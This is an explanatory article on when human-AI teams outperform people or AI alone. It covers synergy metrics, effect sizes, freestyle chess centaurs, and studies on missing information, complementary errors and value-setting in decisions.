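# Human-AI team performance: how much depends on the person, the process and the task

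## What counts as a human-AI team doing better

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that work on the same task and produce one result. A radiologist reading a scan and the program that suggests a diagnosis form such a team, and so do a writer and the chatbot whose draft the writer revises. In 1960 Joseph Licklider, an American psychologist and computing pioneer, imagined a "man-computer symbiosis" in which machines would extend human thinking. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Addressing the Synergy Gap* that in most working systems people instead confirm the AI's recommendation, overrule it or go along with it.

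Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on human-AI teams, and the results look contradictory, partly because the experiments use different baselines. Some compare the team with the person working alone, others with whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. A team can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

### Three results and two comparisons

A complete experiment yields three results on the same task: how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well the two do together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a review of 106 experiments, draw two comparisons from them. Human augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone. Human-AI synergy means that the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone; many papers call this complementarity.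 If H, AI and HAI stand for the results of the person, the AI and the team, then:

- human augmentation: HAI > H
- human-AI synergy: HAI > max(H, AI), where "max" picks the larger of the two

Synergy therefore always includes augmentation, but a team can achieve augmentation without synergy. The baseline for synergy is the member with the better average over all cases, and that member still gets some cases wrong. If the other member gets some of those right, the team has room to do better than either member alone.

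The comparison that matters depends on the alternative to the team. Where law, ethics or safety prevents full automation, a person will make the decision anyway, so it is reasonable to ask only whether the AI helps that person. Elsewhere, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, most people who praise human-AI teams assume that the team beats either member alone, since otherwise one would use the better of the two.

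### Fake reviews and bird images

Vaccaro and colleagues explain the difference with two examples from a single study, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. In that study, 225 online workers each labelled 30 cases. In one task they judged whether a hotel review was genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. In another they identified which of ten species a photographed bird belonged to. For each task, about 25 people worked alone, 25 saw the AI's answer, and 25 saw the AI's answer with a warning about the kinds of cases it often got wrong.

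| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Team against person | Team against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

These are the accuracies in the 2024 review. Both teams did better than people alone (augmentation), but only the bird team also did better than the AI alone (synergy). On the hotel reviews, people would have scored higher by accepting all of the AI's answers.

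The figures match those in the original paper, apart from a trivial difference in unaided accuracy on the hotel reviews, which Cabrera and colleagues put at 56%. More importantly, the team figures appear to come from people who received the warnings, whose estimated gains over unaided workers centre on 14 points for reviews and 8 for birds. People who saw only the AI's answers did not do significantly better than unaided workers on either task, and on the bird task the team outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone only when it had the warnings. The results for two species of woodpecker show why. People working alone could tell them apart fairly well, but those who saw the AI's mostly wrong answers did significantly worse, and the warning brought accuracy back up.

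The researchers also used scripted answers in place of a real AI's. The scripted answers were right in 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 in one difficult group and 1 of 5 in another, for a total of 22 out of 30, or 73%. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate. Scripting gives an experimenter control, but Steyvers and Kumar (2023) note in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that real AI systems tend to agree with people to some degree, including on mistakes, and a scripted AI leaves that out.

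Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that one team succeeded and the other failed because people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. The experiment did not test this hypothesis, and a third task in the same study complicates it. On satellite images, people scored about 90% alone, which left them little room to improve. They were further ahead of the AI than on the bird task, yet neither the AI's answers nor the warnings significantly changed their overall accuracy.

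### Why the AI needs a test of its own

If the hotel-review experiment had not measured the AI alone, it would have reported only that people scored 55% unaided and 69% with help, a gain of 14 points. We couldn't tell from those two scores whether the team had achieved synergy. It would have if the AI scored 60% alone, but if the AI scored 95% alone, human involvement would have lowered accuracy by 26 points.

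Steyvers and Kumar note that when the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can improve by following it every time. A gain over unaided work may then reflect only the quality of the AI, and it is hard to justify involving a person at all, except for ethical or legal reasons.

Experiments often don't measure the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on people working with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They collected 1,955 effect sizes (each a measured difference between two results) from 451 experiments. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a measurement of the AI alone, so about nine in ten can be used to assess augmentation but not synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments that did measure the AI alone may also differ from the rest in other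 ways. The 2024 review avoided this gap by including only studies with all three results, which excluded tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone.

The same advice applies outside the laboratory. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, a plain-language account of the 2024 review, Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have, and recommends randomised trials comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together.

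Synergy also has weaknesses as a measure. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it as a yes-or-no property, which a team has if its error is smaller than both the person's and the AI's. A gain of a tenth of a point therefore counts the same as a gain of twenty points. The test is also relative, so a person who is right 30% of the time and an AI that is right 35% of the time achieve synergy if together they are right 40% of the time, which would be useless in a clinic. Synergy is impossible with an AI that never errs, even though a team that always followed it would never err either. The definition also doesn't account for the time and effort the gain takes, or for whether a better average hides worse results for some group of patients or applicants.

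Average accuracy can also understate the person's value. The preprint of the 2024 review *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone) gives the examples of radiology and bail decisions, where a rare mistake can be extremely harmful. A person who catches a few such mistakes may be worth keeping even if the AI alone has higher average accuracy. This is a reason to weight mistakes by the harm they cause, which still requires measuring the AI alone.

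### Hedges' g

One experiment reports percentages, another minutes, a third marks out of seven. To compare them, reviewers convert each difference into a common unit, the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual results spread around their average. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by that spread, with a correction because small samples tend to exaggerate it:

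g = (average of team − average of baseline) ÷ standard deviation × correction

For two separate groups, the correction is approximately 1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9), where N is the total number of people in both groups.

For the hotel reviews, with 25 people working alone and 25 working with the AI, we assume for illustration that scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 15 points. The team scored 69 − 55 = 14 points higher than the person alone, and 14 ÷ 15 = 0.93. The correction for 50 people is 0.984, so g for augmentation is 0.92. The team scored 4 points lower than the AI alone (69 − 73 = −4), so g for synergy is −0.26 if we assume the same spread and group size. With only five people in each group, the correction would be 0.90 and g for augmentation would fall to 0.84.

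A g of zero means the team and the baseline did equally well on average. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For measures where less is better, such as errors or minutes, reviewers reverse the sign so a positive g always means the team did better.

A large g can go with a modest practical difference. If the scores in the example had spread by only 5 points, the same four-point loss to the AI would give a g of −0.79, close to a large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues add that putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale does not make gains in them equally valuable. Still, g lets researchers average results across many experiments, as the 2024 review did when it found augmentation but no synergy overall.

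### How the two share the work, and what kind of work it is

"Person plus AI" can describe very different processes, a process being the rules for who sees what, in which order, who does which part and who decides. Five arrangements recur:

- Advice: the AI offers an answer or some relevant information, and the person makes the decision.
- Review with a right to override: the AI's decision stands unless the person replaces it with another.
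- Deferral: a rule sends some cases to the AI and the rest to the person.
- Division into subtasks: the person does one part of the job and the AI does another.
- Back-and-forth drafting: the two take turns producing and revising a text, an image or a program.

*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) describes a finer scheme of seven modes. For example, it distinguishes a person who forms an independent judgement before consulting the AI from one who asks for help only when they want it. *A Survey on Human-AI Collaboration with Large Foundation Models* (2024) adds a newer pattern, in which a person supervises AI agents that carry out the work.

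Research has covered these arrangements very unevenly. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments fixed a division of labour in advance, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe them in the preprint's supplement:

| Experiment | Arrangement | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemmer and colleagues (2023), classifying images | The AI keeps the images on which it expects to be more reliable than the person | 67% | 75% | 84% |
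| Lee and colleagues (2021), assessing physiotherapy patients | Therapists give feedback on features of the patient, and the AI produces the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Lai and colleagues (2022), summarising posts | The AI drafts and the person edits | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |

The human-AI teams in Hemmer's and Lee's experiments achieved synergy. The team in Lai's experiment did better than the AI but worse than the person writing alone, so it did not achieve even augmentation. Three experiments are far too few to rank the arrangements, but they show that adding an AI can make a capable person perform worse.

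How team performance is measured also depends on the kind of task. In a decision task, people choose among given answers, as in a diagnosis, or supply a number, as in a forecast. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text, a design or a program. Researchers can usually check a decision against a right answer, but a creation often needs graders, whose marks depend on what they value. The tasks also differ in how the work can be divided. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each reached a complete answer, and the team had to settle on one. When they write a long document, one partner can hand routine parts to the other. In the 2024 review, 336 of the 370 effect sizes came from decision tasks and 34 from creation tasks.

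### Three answers

There are three possible explanations for why some teams beat both of their members and others do not. The first is that the result depends mainly on the process. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, claimed that good rules for working together can outweigh the strength of the person or the machine. The second is that it depends mainly on the person, who may supply knowledge or judgement that the AI lacks. The third is that it depends mainly on the task, including the kind of work and how far apart the person and the AI are in ability.

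The person, the process and the task can interact. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined experiments from the 74 papers behind the 2024 review in which the AI explained its answers. The estimate for synergy was positive when participants also learned the correct answer after each case (g = 0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero) and clearly negative when they did not (g = −0.31). On this reading, the value of an explanation, which is part of the process, depends on whether the person has had the chance to learn when the AI is reliable. Berger and colleagues add that the task limits this learning, because feedback helps little when it arrives late or when the case offers no usable clues. None of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, so the pattern is a correlation between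 studies and could have other causes.

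## The view that process decides, and its origin in chess

The best-known evidence for the view that process decides comes from chess. A person, a program and a team of the two can enter the same tournament, every game has a clear result, and ratings measure how strong the human players are without help. Kasparov based the claim on one such tournament, an online event in 2005.

### Engines and Elo ratings

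A chess engine is a program that chooses moves. It works through possible moves and the replies to them, scores each resulting position by the pieces left and where they stand, and picks the move that leads to the best score against the opponent's best replies. Kasparov (2010), in his *New York Review of Books* essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, writes that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat him in their 1997 match, searched 200 million moves per second. Even at that speed, the search has to stop somewhere. A danger one move past the stopping point doesn't affect the engine's choice, a weakness known as the horizon effect.

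The Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, measures playing strength from past results. The difference between two ratings predicts the score, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

Players with equal ratings can expect 50% of the points. A player rated 200 points above the opponent can expect 76%, and one rated 400 points above can expect 91%. After each game, a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted results. Many club players have ratings between 1400 and 2000, while grandmasters, who hold the game's highest title, are usually around 2500 or above. A player rated 1,000 points below the opponent can expect about one point from 317 games.

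### Advanced chess at León

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, suggested in *New Scientist* a new kind of "consultation chess", in which a player would confer over moves with a machine instead of another person. The idea had its first major public trial in June 1998, when Kasparov played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had a computer to consult and an hour per game. Kasparov called this "advanced chess". The engine checked every plan for tactical blunders, which Kasparov said left the players free to think about strategy.

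The match ended 3–3. Kasparov lost the first game but led after four (The Independent, 1998), before Topalov drew level. Kasparov then won a five-minute play-off in which neither man used a computer. Polhill (1998) called the match "an utterly futile exercise" in the newspaper column *CHESS*.

A month before León, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. He concluded that the computers at León had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. But the two matches also differed in speed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *INTERNATIONAL NEWS* column, the earlier games allowed each player only 25 minutes, a speed at which Topalov had little experience, and both men made oversights. Kasparov said that Topalov should have won the third game. The longer games at León might have narrowed the gap even without computers. And since no engine played alone in either match, the results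 don't show whether a grandmaster with an engine was better than the engine alone.

León held more advanced chess events over the next few years. In 1999 the Indian grandmaster Viswanathan Anand beat the former world champion Anatoly Karpov, partly because he managed his time better. Rediff, an Indian news site, described Anand using an engine to work out attacking lines while Karpov, with less than a minute left, had no time to consult the computer. Anand won again in 2000 and 2001 and lost to the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. By June 2003 León had gone back to ordinary chess, as ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov* (2003) noted.

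By then players called the combination of person and engine a centaur, after the mythical creature that is half man and half horse. O'Toole (2026), in *centaur / reverse centaur*, a discussion on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the word to an online chess forum in December 2001, where one user wrote "Centaur/Advanced chess" as if the term were already familiar and another explained it. Later writers often credit Kasparov with coining the word, but Dave Wilton, who started the discussion, could neither confirm nor refute this.

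### The 2005 freestyle tournament

At León, two grandmasters played each other, each with a computer. Freestyle chess removed the restriction on who could play. In *Freestyle Blitz Tournament August 7*, Althofer and Klaustermeyer (2004) invited "anything that plays chess" to an online event with seven minutes per player. Entrants could be single people, single computers or teams of any make-up.

A much larger event, the PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament, followed in May and June 2005 on a server run by ChessBase, a German company that sells chess software, including the engine Fritz. ChessBase's *The $20,000 free-for-all chess tournament* (2005) set out the rules, which allowed any kind of help, including engines, opening books and telephone advice from a former world champion. Untitled players had to get through a seven-round qualifier to reach the eight-round main event, which grandmasters,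 other titled players and prominent computer teams entered directly. Each player in the main event had 60 minutes per game, with 15 seconds added after each move. The best eight then played knock-out matches of four games.

The prize money came from the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, which was also developing Hydra, a chess supercomputer with specialised hardware. Hydra was far stronger than any unaided person. Later that June its 32-processor version beat Michael Adams, Britain's top grandmaster, by 5.5–0.5, as ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) reported. Two Hydra machines entered the freestyle event, and many people expected them to win it. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) gives the scores from the main event:

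| Entry | People involved during play | Machine | Score out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZackS | Two amateurs | Several engines on three ordinary PCs | 6.5 |
| V_Dobrov | A grandmaster and a colleague | Computers | 5.5 |
| Dieb Fritz | None | Deep Fritz and Deep Shredder on a four-processor server | 5.0 |
| Ares01 | Some human intervention | Hydra, 32 processors | 4.0 |
| Zor_Champ | None | Hydra, 16 processors | 3.5 |

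The Hydra team said it had installed the 32-processor version only two days before the start and had not fully tested it. Dieb Fritz is a better comparison with ZackS because it ran engines closely related to those ZackS used, on stronger hardware and without people. It lost in the quarter-finals to the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who was working with a less powerful computer.

Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. In ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), published before the semi-finals, the organisers concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player on the planet. ZackS, however, was an anonymous team. It had won the qualifier with 6 out of 7 and the main event by a full point, so everybody assumed that at least one grandmaster was helping, and according to one rumour it was Kasparov.

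ZackS then beat Kosyrev in the semi-final and the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from a colleague rated above 2600, in the final. ZackS won the final 2.5–1.5, with one win and three draws, and received a $10,000 prize. The winners were Steven Cramton, who coached football and snowboarding at a school in New Hampshire, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gave their ratings on the American scale as 1685 and 1398 (a later profile has 1381 for Stephen) and noted that some of their opponents were rated 1,000 points higher. They used three computers and four engines (Fritz, Shredder, Junior and a version of Tiger). Kasparov denied any involvement.

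### Kasparov's two comparisons

In his 2010 essay, Kasparov drew a general lesson from the tournament: "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He found it more remarkable that the same combination was also superior to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

The first comparison is between a team and a machine. It resembles the test for human-AI synergy, since an engine was by then the stronger member of almost any team, but it is harder because the team has to beat a machine stronger than its own. ZackS finished ahead of Dieb Fritz and both Hydras using consumer engines on home computers.

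The second comparison is between teams, to explain why some do better than others. It can't establish synergy, because one team could outperform another even if the engine alone would beat both. But the claim based on it is the bolder one about process, that a good way of working can make up for a large difference in human ability.

The strongest version of the argument starts from the fact that by 2005 a cheap program could beat most grandmasters, and every serious team had one. An engine that checks each move removes most of a grandmaster's usual advantage over a club player, because it catches the blunders that normally separate them. The remaining differences between teams must then come largely from how they use their engines. Suppose that engines cancelled three-quarters of a 1,000-point rating gap. The weaker side, still 250 points behind, would be expected to score only 19%, yet ZackS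 scored 62.5% in the final. Something else must have more than made up the difference, and Kasparov argues that it was process.

A final of four games with one decisive result is weak evidence by itself, though ZackS had also scored 12.5 out of 15 in the two earlier stages. A more serious problem is that nobody measured the quality of the processes separately from the results. Most of the quarter-finalists kept their methods secret. The main reason to call the process of the three grandmasters in the semi-finals inferior is that they lost, yet ChessBase described them as working "very efficiently" with their computers and human colleagues.

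The term "weak human" also needs qualifying, because Cramton and Stephen were weak at chess by tournament standards but knew engines extremely well. Stephen told ChessBase during the event that his main qualification was having played over 10,000 engine games on the server. Another team could copy a rule such as "compare two engines before every move" more easily than a feel for when Fritz misjudges a position, which belongs to the person who spent years acquiring it. Kasparov's own explanation, that the winners were skilled at "coaching" their computers, covers both the rule and the feel.

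### How a better process could help

The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). Although this is their own account, written after they won, it is detailed enough to show several ways process could affect a team's strength.

The first concerns what the engines search. Cramton and Stephen usually began with three or fewer candidate moves, drawn from their own experience or from moves that ranked highly across the engines. Each then explored different lines, and when one of them found a strong continuation, they examined it together. Guiding the search this way can extend how far ahead an engine calculates. Suppose an engine calculates 16 turns ahead. If a person enters the next six turns of a promising line and restarts the search from there, the engine reaches 22 turns ahead on that line. To get that far alone, the engine would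 have had to spread its time over many other lines. The gain depends on picking the right line, since a deep search of a bad one wastes time.

The team also compared engines, mainly Shredder and Fritz. Engines of that period valued features of a position differently, so a disagreement could show where more analysis was worthwhile. Cramton and Stephen sometimes overruled the engines. In the decisive game against Dobrov, nearly every engine preferred a quiet pawn move on move 23. They moved their queen instead, because they thought it would force Dobrov's queen onto a worse square before his central pawns could advance. A few moves later Fritz still rated Dobrov's position as slightly better, but ZackS won. The win doesn't prove that the override was right, since the engines' move might have won too.

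The team did much of the work for that game before it began. In the first game, Dobrov had found a good answer to their main system against the Najdorf, a popular defence for Black. For the third game they switched to a backup that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. They chose the order of their early moves to steer Dobrov, who rarely played the Najdorf, into the version they knew best. Opening books considered Black to be fine after White's usual 16th move. The team instead played a pawn advance that Stephen had found in a correspondence game, which led to a position full of problems for Black.

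Preparation also saved time. When ZackS played that pawn advance, the seconds added after each move had left them with two minutes more than they started with, while Dobrov had used about six minutes. They later used the extra time to test which plans worked. The same method had failed them in their quarter-final against Jörg Blauert, a German international master (the title below grandmaster). They could not resolve a complicated position in the time available, chose a poor move and nearly lost. In the next game they argued over how to continue and missed a chance to win.

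Consultation takes time, and more partners can make a team worse. At the second PAL/CSS tournament, in early 2006, a Czech team called Equidistance had four players and six computers. Arno Nickel, a German correspondence grandmaster, wrote in ChessBase that coordinating so many put the team in great danger of constant time trouble. Nickel's own team of two had strictly divided the work while preparing but also ran short of time in some games.

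Games at that event were shorter, with 45 minutes per player and five extra seconds per move. Unaided engines did much better than in 2005. Vigi Varkey won the main round with 7.5 out of 8 by letting the engine Rybka play without interference, while most of the 30 titled players failed to reach the final. A centaur, Zorchamp, still won the tournament overall. For the third event, the organisers returned to the longer time limit to take some pressure off the centaurs.

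Strong players continued to do well. The runner-up in early 2006 was a team of a grandmaster and two international masters, one of whom, Vasik Rajlich, had written the chess program Rybka. Rajlich won the third tournament that summer and won again a year later, when a 32-processor computer came sixth, according to Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. ChessBase reported that the eighth event, in April 2008, attracted more than 90 players and teams from about 25 countries. Centaurs generally finished ahead in these years, but the winners were not usually weak players with a better process.

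### Kasparov against the World

An earlier game separately supports the idea that coordination matters. In 1999 Kasparov played a single game over the internet against "the World", a team that anyone could join. In *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, Krush and Regan (1999) describe how it worked. Kasparov moved every other day. Four young players appointed by the organisers as coaches published their recommendations, and people then had until the next morning to vote. The reply with the most votes became the World's move. About 50,000 people from more than 75 countries took part over four months.

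Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American, was the only coach who worked closely with the players analysing the game on its public bulletin boards. On move 10 she proposed a new queen move she had found while studying positions on a pocket chess set. It narrowly won the vote, and Kasparov called it an important contribution to chess. On move 26 the best idea came from someone posting as "Yasha". Krush asked the grandmaster Ron Henley to examine the variations that worried her, and after he found answers overnight, she recommended the move to the voters. She also kept a public tree of the analysis so people could see which lines others had already refuted.

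Krush estimated that casual voters cast 90 to 95% of the votes. Without someone to bring them the analysis, the work on the bulletin boards might have been wasted. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played the move she recommended. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but said he often couldn't tell who was ahead until after move 51. The World offered far more resistance than anyone would have expected from its individual members. It also offered more than it had in an earlier game, which was played under a different system and which Karpov won easily.

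A sceptic can explain much of this without crediting the crowd. Votes for bad moves scatter, so a few thousand people who follow expert advice can outvote them. The experts were also very strong. Alexander Khalifman, who won the international chess federation's world championship during the game, supplied one of the World's best ideas, and everyone had two days per move to check it. The World may therefore have played at the level of a small group of experts. But those experts needed someone to connect them, and Krush, who did so, was not the strongest player among them. Engines had a supporting role, so the game is better evidence about coordination among people than about human-AI teams.

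### From a chess result to a general rule

Kasparov's sentence was soon discussed outside chess. In March 2010, weeks after the essay appeared, the blog post *The geek shall inherit the earth* quoted it and asked whether the formula would hold for other partnerships between people and computers. Business writers tended to think it would. In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee used freestyle chess as a model of how workers could race with machines instead of against them.

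The American economist Tyler Cowen went furthest in turning this view into a rule about work. In *Average Is Over* (2013), he argued from freestyle chess that teams of people and computers are the best teams, and that the person operating the machine need not be an expert in the task. He predicted that earnings would increasingly depend on how well people worked with intelligent machines. He also said that below a certain level of skill, the person makes the team worse than the machine alone, a condition that popular versions of his argument tend to omit.

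Other retellings were looser. A 2015 article in the trade magazine *KM World*, which O'Toole's mailing-list discussion quotes, includes Kasparov's remark that human strategy combined with a computer's tactics was "overwhelming" and presents it as his conclusion about Cramton and Stephen. In the essay, the remark describes the earlier rounds, and the example just before it is a strong player with a laptop. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, applied the chess model to combat under the name "centaur warfighting". Kasparov repeated the formula in his book *Deep Thinking* (2017). A blog review of the book, *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, misdates the tournament to 1995, when engines were far weaker.

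Chess was changing while the rule spread. In 2013, when *Average Is Over* appeared, Cowen and others were finding it harder to see any major advantage for centaurs over engines playing alone. In 2017, Kasparov was still confident that an engine with the right operator could beat the best engine playing alone.

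## The view that people supply what the machine lacks

Most work is unlike chess, where a player and an engine see the same position and the rules fix the goal. A doctor may know something about a patient that is missing from the records, and two patients with the same illness may want different treatments. People who think the person matters most in a human-AI team start from such differences and make four arguments: people know facts that the AI lacks, they make different mistakes from the AI, they decide what the team should aim for, and they can be held responsible for the result. Only the first two arguments imply that a team will score higher than the AI alone, but the other two would justify a human role even if it didn't.

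### The broken leg

In the 1950s, the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of missing facts. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's age, field and personality that the professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in its data.

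Meehl thought formulas usually predicted better than clinicians did. People can be too quick to see exceptions like the broken leg. A broken leg is unmistakable and means the professor will almost certainly stay in. A loan officer's impression that an applicant seemed nervous is much weaker evidence, but it can feel like the same kind of exception.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show that in yes-or-no decisions, a team of a person and an AI beats both members if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than they are wrong. This assumes that the AI is more accurate than the person on average, and that the team never departs from an answer that both gave. For example, suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 cases right and a person overrides it in ten. The team gets 82 right if six of the overrides correct a mistake and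 four introduce one, and 78 if four correct a mistake and six introduce one.

Having extra facts isn't enough to ensure better decisions. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) reports an experiment that prompted people to think about information the model did not have. The prompts changed how people combined that information with the model's output, but the effects on accuracy were more complex than the researchers had expected. The researchers suspected that the results also depended on whether the extra facts added anything to the model's information and whether people could practise with immediate feedback.

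### A photograph that only the person sees

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, ran two experiments to separate an advantage in information from an advantage in capability. The first tested information. The researchers trained an AI to estimate house prices from the street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but withheld a photograph of each house from it.

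Online participants estimated the prices of 15 houses. For each house they gave their own estimate, saw the AI's, and then adjusted the AI's figure to produce the team's answer. The analysis covered 101 people, of whom 48 saw the photographs and 53 saw only the same kind of data as the AI. These were the average errors:

| Condition | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without photograph | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 |
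| With photograph | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 |

Only the team with photographs did significantly better than the AI alone, so only that team clearly achieved synergy. The photographs reduced people's own errors by about $51,000, but the team's errors by only about $12,000.

Hemmer and colleagues also calculated how much a team could have gained by always using whichever of the two estimates was closer to the true price. With photographs, that would have reduced the AI's average error by $61,970. People achieved 45% of this reduction, or $27,860, compared with 34% of a smaller possible reduction without photographs. Their other adjustments, including changes to AI estimates that were already closer than their own, added a net $12,789 to the error, which left the overall gain of about $15,000.

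The main limitation is that no AI in the experiment had the photographs. The result shows that a person with a photograph can improve on an AI without one. Many models can now take photographs as input, and an AI that used them might have matched the team. The argument from missing facts has the same weakness in general, because the person's advantage may disappear once someone gives the model the fact. A doctor who knows about the broken leg can often type it in. The doctor is still useful as a source of information, but that is no reason for the doctor to make the final decision.

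Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to acquire more of these facts. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning is not feasible because the knowledge it needs is scattered across the economy. They argue that powerful AI could record local knowledge that people now carry only in their heads, and could process far more of it. If so, people will have fewer facts that AI lacks. They will probably still have some, since a patient may tell a nurse something after the AI has made its recommendation, and some facts are too rare or too private for anyone to record.

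### Different mistakes

A person and an AI can make mistakes on different cases even when they have identical information. In an example from Hemmer and colleagues with 25 decisions, the AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, but both are wrong on only five. A team that always chose the right member's answer would make five mistakes, eight fewer than the AI alone. If the AI's 13 mistakes had all been among the person's 15, choosing between their answers could not have improved on the AI. The possible gain therefore depends on how often each fails and on their error correlation, meaning how far they tend to fail on the same cases.

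Their second experiment tested this with distorted pictures of objects such as aeroplanes, dogs and cars. The person and the AI saw the same pictures, so neither had extra information. The researchers trained one AI in the ordinary way and a second on people's answers as well as the correct ones, to encourage it to learn the pictures that people found difficult. They selected 15 pictures on which each AI made four mistakes, an error rate of 26.7%.

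Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 76 worked with the ordinary AI and 68 with the complementary one. People in both groups got about 30% of the pictures wrong before seeing the AI's answer. The team's error rate was 24.7% with the ordinary AI and 14.6% with the complementary one. Both teams achieved synergy, but the gain over the AI alone was about two percentage points with the ordinary AI and twelve with the complementary one.

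People with the complementary AI achieved 89% of the possible gain from choosing the right team member's answer, compared with 58% for the other group. Hemmer and colleagues had reason to fear that they would do worse, since people may stop trusting an AI that fails on pictures they find easy. A likely explanation for the result is that such mistakes are easy to catch, because someone who can clearly see a dog is unlikely to accept "aeroplane".

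But the complementary AI was less accurate overall, with an error rate of 33.8% on the full set of test pictures, against 26.7% for the ordinary AI. The two were equally accurate in the experiment only because the researchers chose the pictures that way. The result shows how much different mistakes can help when accuracy is equal, but not whether they are worth losing seven percentage points of accuracy.

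Results from medicine are less encouraging. Campagner and colleagues re-examined seven studies in which clinicians diagnosed a case, saw an AI's answer (simulated in five) and then made a final decision. The teams achieved synergy in three studies, and in all three the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI, though in one by only about a point. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the team did worse than the AI.

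Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But by their own counts, clinicians in the four unsuccessful studies did not often give in to the AI when it was wrong and they were right. They kept their answer in 85–91% of those cases. They also kept their answer in 59–84% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, which lost more correct answers than their corrections of the AI gained.

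The argument from different mistakes would be weaker if the AI's remaining mistakes were all on cases that people also get wrong. A second AI would also weaken it, because the other team member doesn't have to be human for the argument to hold. A differently trained model might offer the same benefit at a lower cost.

A mathematical result limits both performance arguments. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that a team can outperform both its members only if the AI, as it improves, becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them. The more the AI's information overlaps with the person's, the later the AI becomes helpful and the sooner it can replace them, so the range of AI ability in which a team is worth having narrows.

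### Goals and values

The third argument is that someone has to decide what counts as a good result. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* that clinicians, for instance, differ in how they weigh false alarms against missed cases.

Suppose two programs each screen 1,000 people, 50 of whom have a disease. Program A misses 20 of the 50 and raises 30 false alarms, so it is right 95% of the time. Program B misses five and raises 95 false alarms, so it is right 90% of the time. B finds 15 more cases than A but raises 65 more false alarms. B is better if a missed case does more than 65 ÷ 15, or about 4.3, times as much harm as a false alarm. Data can help people estimate the consequences of each mistake, but someone still has to decide how much those consequences matter.

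Accuracy also does not measure other things people value, such as fairness and patients' trust. Ferrario and colleagues think synergy is worth pursuing only within limits set by such values.

This argument gives no reason to expect a higher score on a measure somebody has already chosen, or to think that a person must take part in every decision. A hospital could decide how to weigh missed cases against false alarms, choose a program on that basis and let it run. It would then need people to set and revise the goal, but not to read each scan.

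The case for involving a person in each decision is stronger when values differ between cases, as when one patient would accept a risky operation and another would refuse it. But someone could also tell the AI what the patient prefers. If AI systems became better than doctors at predicting what patients want, doctors' understanding of those wishes would no longer be a reason to involve them, though patients would still have the right to decide.

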